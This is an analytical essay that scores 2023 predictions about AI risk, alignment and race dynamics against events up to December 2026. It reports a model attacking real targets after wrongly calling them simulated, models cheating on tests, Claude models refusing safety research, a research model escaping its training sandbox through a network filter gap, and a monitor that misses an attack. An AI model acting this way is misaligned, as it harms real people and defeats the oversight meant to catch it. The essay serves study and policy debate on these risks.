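AISI then built simulated copies of the exercise to find out why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. AISI also reported that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate, which simple confusion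 can't explain. The researchers found similar but less pronounced results in other companies' models.

Newer Claude models attacked less in AISI's tests. Anthropic saw the same improvement in its replica of the tests, where Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations differ about the cause. Anthropic credits better training, and found that adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of training. AISI points out that the newer models were more likely to say they were being tested.

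Both explanations could be true. In Anthropic's replica, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was. So the drop from 80% to 30% is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how often the newer models would attack a real target.

### Did misalignment grow worse?

Claim 7, that misalignment would become more egregious as models grew more powerful, had partly held by the end of 2025. Models were cheating on tests. However, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) found no confirmed case of four leading models sabotaging safety research, although two Claude models often refused to take part in the research. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe through misaligned actions at "very low, but not fully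 negligible".

The prediction held in full by December 2026. Anthropic judged the behaviour in its four incidents more severe than anything it had previously reported. But Miotti and Alfour's explanation looks doubtful. They expected further optimisation to make models worse, whereas Anthropic found that biased reasoning didn't increase over the course of reinforcement learning and had generally declined from one released model to the next. Anthropic also found no new kind of misalignment, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. A simpler explanation is that a more capable model can do more damage with the same faults.

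In his argument with Christiano, Alfour was right that laboratory tests could miss problems that appear outside the lab, since Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as in these incidents. But Alfour was wrong that an AI would wait until it was powerful enough to succeed. Models misbehaved in public, and researchers could then reproduce and measure the behaviour, much as Christiano had hoped. These warnings were milder than the ones Christiano had described, in which an AI tries to overpower the people overseeing it.

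### How well alignment training works

Claim 6, that RLHF and other fine-tuning had not worked well, is hard to judge because companies have since added many other kinds of training. The combined training works for everyday use, but it is harder to tell whether good behaviour learned in one setting carries over to a very different one.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on a test built from fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its results on the test but not in separate audits, so this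 kind of training can make a model look safer than it is.

Seven months later, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey was less optimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two findings are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues showed only that some training carries over.

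METR's reviewers didn't give alignment training much credit either. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the new rating as a best guess, mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

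Their review was light, relying only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Even so, if the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, it will rise as they improve unless training or safeguards improve too. Claim 6 was partly right at both dates. It was too harsh about ordinary use, but neither RLHF nor its successors have made strong models dependable in unfamiliar situations.

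### Explaining a model's decisions

Researchers can now explain some of a model's decisions, which was barely possible in February 2023. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers traced how the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at particular answers. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first represented Texas internally and then used that to reach Austin. The researchers checked this by replacing the internal representation of Texas with that of another state, which changed the answer.

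Their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and analysing a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours. The runs in Anthropic's 2026 incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Examining Mythos 5's internals in those incidents produced only weak evidence that some of its statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state warranted. Anthropic never found a single root cause for the biased reasoning.

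The investigators relied mainly on the reasoning that models write out as they work. This gave people something to read, which partly counters Alfour's worry about models that keep notes. But the text isn't always an accurate record. In July, Anthropic took Claude's talk of a simulation as evidence of what Claude believed. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis.

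Claim 5, that nobody understands how large models reach their decisions, was true at both dates. Interpretability research has advanced a little, but most of what a large model does remains unexplained.

### Predicting what models can do

Less than a month after Conjecture's post, OpenAI reported in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had successfully forecast GPT-4's final training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from smaller models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also forecast GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems.

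The same document has an example of the opposite. In one test, models judge whether a bet was wise given the odds at the time, whatever the result. Larger models had been getting worse at it, so anyone extending the trend would have expected GPT-4 to do badly, but it did very well. Since then, METR's time horizons have followed a fairly smooth curve, but nobody could have predicted from it that Claude, which had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis by August 2026, would help Levent Alpöge prove it by November.

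Conjecture's view was more dramatic. In *Shah (DeepMind) and Leahy (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes*, also from December 2022, Connor Leahy expected capabilities to increase rapidly and behaviour to diverge far from what developers wanted. The broad measures show faster progress but no single leap of that kind. One could still come, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its analysis that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

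Developers also struggle to measure what a finished model can do. Anthropic's August report rated the risk from automated AI research as low, but models scored too close to the top of the company's best task-based tests for the results to be informative. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

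Claim 8 therefore partly held at both dates. Miotti and Alfour were right that many of the specific abilities that matter for safety could not be predicted, but wrong if they meant that nobody could predict anything about a new model. Their forecast that developers would know even less about larger models looks stronger in 2026 than in 2025, because models have been exceeding what the tests can measure.

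### Conjecture's alternative

A week after the post recommended the narrower aim of keeping AI systems bounded, Leahy and Alfour proposed a way to do this in *Cognitive Emulation: A Naive AI Safety Proposal* (2023). Engineers would build a system that reasons in human-like steps they can follow, and would keep the parts they don't understand as small as possible. They could then say in advance what the system could and couldn't do. It wouldn't have to share human values perfectly, because its limits would stop it from doing great harm.

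One of Alfour's own arguments in his debate with Christiano also applies to bounded systems. He had argued that a well-aligned model could still become part of a larger system that nobody had aligned. Similarly, a user can connect many bounded systems to one another and to outside tools, and limits on each part don't guarantee a limit on the whole. A system restricted to steps people can follow may also be weaker than one without that restriction, which makes it harder to sell.

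In a December 2024 roadmap, Conjecture recast the idea as "cognitive software", which engineers would build from parts they could inspect and test, as they do with other software. It presented this as an alternative to "scaling up blackbox, monolithic neural network models as fast as possible". Conjecture does not appear to have published a test in which such a system matched a leading model while staying within stated limits. As of December 2026, the strongest models are still large neural networks that their developers only partly understand.

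AI companies have instead tried to limit those models from outside, by isolating them from the internet and monitoring them with other AI systems. Anthropic tested its monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. Those that block actions as they happen did well, and the filters on its public model, Claude Fable 5, would have stopped all three attacks. But a new monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst attack, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated.

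## Did anything slow the race?

Companies were racing to build AGI when Miotti and Alfour wrote their post, and they still are. As of December 2026, no law in the United States, Britain or the European Union limits how fast they may train stronger models. Miotti and Alfour were less accurate about the companies' attitudes. OpenAI expressed interest in slowing down six days after the post appeared, but it did not announce a pause in training for safety reasons until August 2026.

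### The position in February 2023

Claim 9, that a race was under way, was true. Microsoft had directly challenged Google with its Bing chatbot, and one LessWrong reader wrote that Google had "essentially panicked" over ChatGPT.

Claim 10, that no regulation had slowed AGI development, had one exception. In October 2022, the US government restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used to train large models. This made the best hardware hard for Chinese labs to buy, but did not limit what American labs could train.

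Claim 11, that no major lab had helped to slow the race or shown interest in doing so, was less well supported. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI had already promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first. Less than three weeks after the post, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Miotti and Alfour had said only that they didn't know of any such lab, and delaying a release is not the same as delaying training. But the disclosure suggests that at least one lab had worried about adding to the race.

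OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* followed on 24 February. The company wrote that labs might at some point need independent review before they trained new systems, and that the most advanced labs might have to agree to limit the growth of their computing power. It also thought that coordination to slow down "at critical junctures will likely be important".

OpenAI did not say when that point would come or how anyone would recognise it. The Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared the statement to an oil company's promise to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. The suspicion was reasonable, but claim 11 covered public interest as well as action, and OpenAI had now publicly shown interest.

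### Who was in the race

Adept, one of the companies the post named, gave up its plan to build general intelligence in June 2024, when Amazon hired its chief executive, David Luan, and much of its team. DeepMind merged with Google's other main AI group in April 2023 to form Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind and OpenAI were both among the leaders at the end of 2025 and in December 2026. Microsoft gave OpenAI money and computing power, but Microsoft's own models never led the field.

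The post's big omission was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded in 2021. Anthropic was level with OpenAI and Google by the end of 2025, and by November 2026 its Claude Fable 5.2 shared the top of Epoch AI's index with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek, both founded after the post, also joined the race. It therefore gained more serious competitors than it lost, and claim 9 held at both scoring dates.

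### What the laws do

A measure counts against claim 10 only if it limits or delays the training of more capable models. Many governments have regulated AI since 2023, but most of their rules cover how companies use models or what they disclose.

| Measure | What it does | Does it limit or delay training? |
|---|---|---|
| US chip export controls (from October 2022) | Restrict sales of advanced chips to China | Yes, but only in China |
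| US executive order (October 2023) | Made developers report very large training runs and share safety-test results, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | No |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Makes developers of the largest models assess risks and report serious incidents | No |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Would have required a safety plan and a means of shutdown before training began | Possibly, but the governor vetoed it |
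| California's SB 53 (2025) | Makes developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents | No |
| EU amendment (July 2026) | Postpones duties for high-risk uses and bans "nudification" apps | No |
| UK Artificial Superintelligence Bill (September 2026) | Would ban the development of superintelligence | It would, but the government opposes it |
| Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal (September 2026) | Would force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI | It would, but it is not law |

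SB 1047 came closest to slowing American labs. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down. But a well-organised lab could have met those conditions without training more slowly, so even this bill might have had little effect on the pace.

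The EU AI Act lets the European Commission order a company to withdraw a dangerous model from the European market, which could indirectly discourage companies from training one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with SB 53 and the EU Act, applies mainly to models the company has already released. It also covers some internal use where a model might get around oversight. The 2026 amendment loosened the Act by delaying the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

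Export controls are the only measure that has clearly held back training. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. The US has since relaxed the controls, and in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips in China.

The September 2026 bills would pass the test if they became law. Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the British bill, which would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems" (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it. The government refused, calling the bill the wrong approach. Backbench bills rarely become law without government support.

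International efforts have also stopped short of binding limits. At the United Nations that month, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). Claim 10 partly held at both dates, because it was right about the leading labs but wrong about China.

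### What the labs did

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter asking every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading lab did. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, incorporated xAI that same month.

The labs then began to publish safety frameworks, which describe what a company will do if its models reach certain levels of danger. OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. It committed OpenAI, on paper, to stop developing any model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards.

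OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar safeguards, which shows that a promise to slow down can depend on what competitors do. One critic, quoted by Fortune (2025), accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad to see an update. By the end of 2025 no lab had announced that its framework had stopped a training run.

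That changed in August 2026. After its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI found early signs that its next model, Astra, might have reached the framework's critical level for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It also required new monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research".

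This did delay training, so it passes the test, but the delay didn't immediately spread to other labs. Anthropic had said a few days earlier that it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its own risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither company was stopping. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, defended the pause, arguing that pacing means giving a lab as long as it needs to meet a safety standard.

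On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that the industry had to improve its models more slowly, because AI was speeding up its own development and the Hugging Face attack showed what a more capable swarm of agents might do. According to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all backed him within nine hours.

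Amodei did not want to stop training. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, then agree on safety standards and limits with the help of democratic governments, and finally seek agreements with China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has since begun working with such evaluators. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman promised to follow. Outside evaluators can check whether a lab keeps its promises, but this slows the lab only if it has promised to go slower.

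Eight days later OpenAI paused again, and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. One of its research models had found a gap in the filter on a system that looks up internet addresses, and used it to escape a restricted training environment. OpenAI's kill switch also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI has since cut frontier training off from the live internet and built a system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* that November. A model must now also pass a review before OpenAI's staff can use it, and another before release.

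Claim 11 partly held at the end of 2025, when labs had talked about slowing down but none had announced that it had stopped training to do so. The claim had failed by December 2026.

### How much the pauses mattered

The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. With METR's time horizon doubling every four months, a two-week delay would leave a lab's horizon about 8% shorter. OpenAI was set back further than that, because its largest run stayed on hold for longer and some research moved slowly even after it resumed. But an improved version of Astra was on sale by mid-November.

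Computing power also kept growing. Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth slowed long before the labs began to talk about pacing, so pacing can't have caused the slowdown.

Spending also suggests that the race has not slowed. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) reported that Anthropic had about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Much of that money will pay for running models for customers, and a company can own a lot of chips and still train carefully. But a lab with commitments that large needs fast-growing revenue to meet them, which makes a long pause harder to afford.

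Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was calling for a slower race while it was winning and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf granted that Amodei's worry might be sincere but doubted that the industry should police itself. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their pledges were a bid to capture the regulators. OpenAI's second pause partly met Sacks's challenge, though OpenAI paused because its containment had failed rather than to let anyone else catch up on safety.

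### The case for not slowing down

Miotti and Alfour list eight arguments against slowing down. One reader in 2023 thought the most plausible was that an authoritarian country would build AGI first. This reader could imagine Europe, Britain and perhaps the US slowing down, but not China or Russia. Another reader replied that American regulation might gain a few years, and that China would be easier to persuade if the US wasn't racing ahead itself.

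Chinese labs have followed closely since then. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1, months after OpenAI first showed it. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones, which gives the US a little room to slow down. Amodei accepts this limit, warning that if democracies slow by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them. He wants to keep the export controls because a bigger lead would allow a longer slowdown.

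Critics from both sides criticized this position. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thought any slowdown would help a rival. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that the US could not simply stop, but argued that Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than shown it. Bauschard asked which abilities China would need to lead in, and how a slight advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter.

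China has shown little sign so far that it would join a slowdown. *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, dismissed the executives' pledges as an attempt to keep their hold on the market. But the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The rival-state argument is therefore a good reason not to stop alone for years, but a poor one for refusing to slow down by a few weeks or months or to ask China for an agreement.

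A similar argument is that a careful lab should reach AGI before a careless one. Anthropic is the best test of this. Amodei calls the company's strategy a "race to the top", in which it builds safely, succeeds commercially and puts pressure on others to copy its safety practices. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. The quick support for his September essay suggests that a leading lab has influence. But Anthropic also became another strong competitor, and in August OpenAI paused while Anthropic did not. If a lab's reputation for caution doesn't predict which lab will stop first, it is a weak reason to want that lab to win.

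*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 joint statement by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It blamed this pressure more than any particular lab, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a joint slowdown.

The argument that stronger AI would help with safety has held up better. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its best safety work had come from its most capable models, and it now uses models to monitor other models and test their containment. Amodei thinks the 2023 pause letter made little sense because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have taught researchers little.

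But in Miotti and Alfour's version, the argument was also to race now and "do safety later". Amodei himself says that models are now strong enough to study and that safety work still hasn't kept up. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. So the 2023 argument for speed supports slowing down in 2026, at least for someone who accepts his premises.

Another argument on the list was that a big accident might alert people to the danger. One reader wanted companies to let weak models cause minor trouble online, so that regulators would act before stronger models arrived. Something like this happened by accident in 2026, when the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody but did more to slow OpenAI than three years of open letters had. The attack has not yet led to a law that limits training.

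The last argument with much evidence behind it is that if AGI comes soon, it will have fewer chips to use to improve itself or take over. OpenAI made a version of this case in its February 2023 statement. But Lovely pointed out in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* that Altman was soon working to expand the supply of chips, which would remove the benefit. Epoch AI's figures show the supply growing fast, so an AGI built in 2028 would have far more hardware available than one built in 2023.

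### Miotti's campaign for a ban

The eighth argument on the list was that policymakers were clueless and would fail if they tried to slow AI down. Miotti has since tried to prove it wrong. In October 2024 he and three co-authors published *A Narrow Path*, a plan for governments to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. In the first phase, countries would license the training of powerful models and ban AI systems that can improve other AI systems or break out of their environments. They would then build international institutions to stop anyone from defecting, and only then develop more powerful AI under human control. Almost every part of the first phase would pass the test for slowing training.

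Miotti's non-profit, ControlAI, has taken a simpler version to legislators. According to its campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, its staff have briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the US, Britain, Canada and Germany, and over 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers support the campaign. ControlAI also published the letter to Burnham in favour of Sobel's bill. The same month, Miotti called in TIME for a ban on superintelligence.

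These are the campaign's own figures. Signing a statement is also much less politically risky than voting for a ban that the government opposes. The British supporters make up roughly a tenth of the members of the two Houses of Parliament. ControlAI isn't solely responsible for the interest in a ban, since the incidents of summer 2026 frightened many politicians who had never heard from it.

Still, a bill to ban superintelligence, backed by former ministers, would have seemed far-fetched in February 2023. The bill counts against the view that politicians can't understand the problem. But Miotti and Alfour had only reported that view, and their post ended by insisting that people could do a lot. The campaign has so far persuaded individual lawmakers, but no government has yet stopped a company from training a more powerful model.
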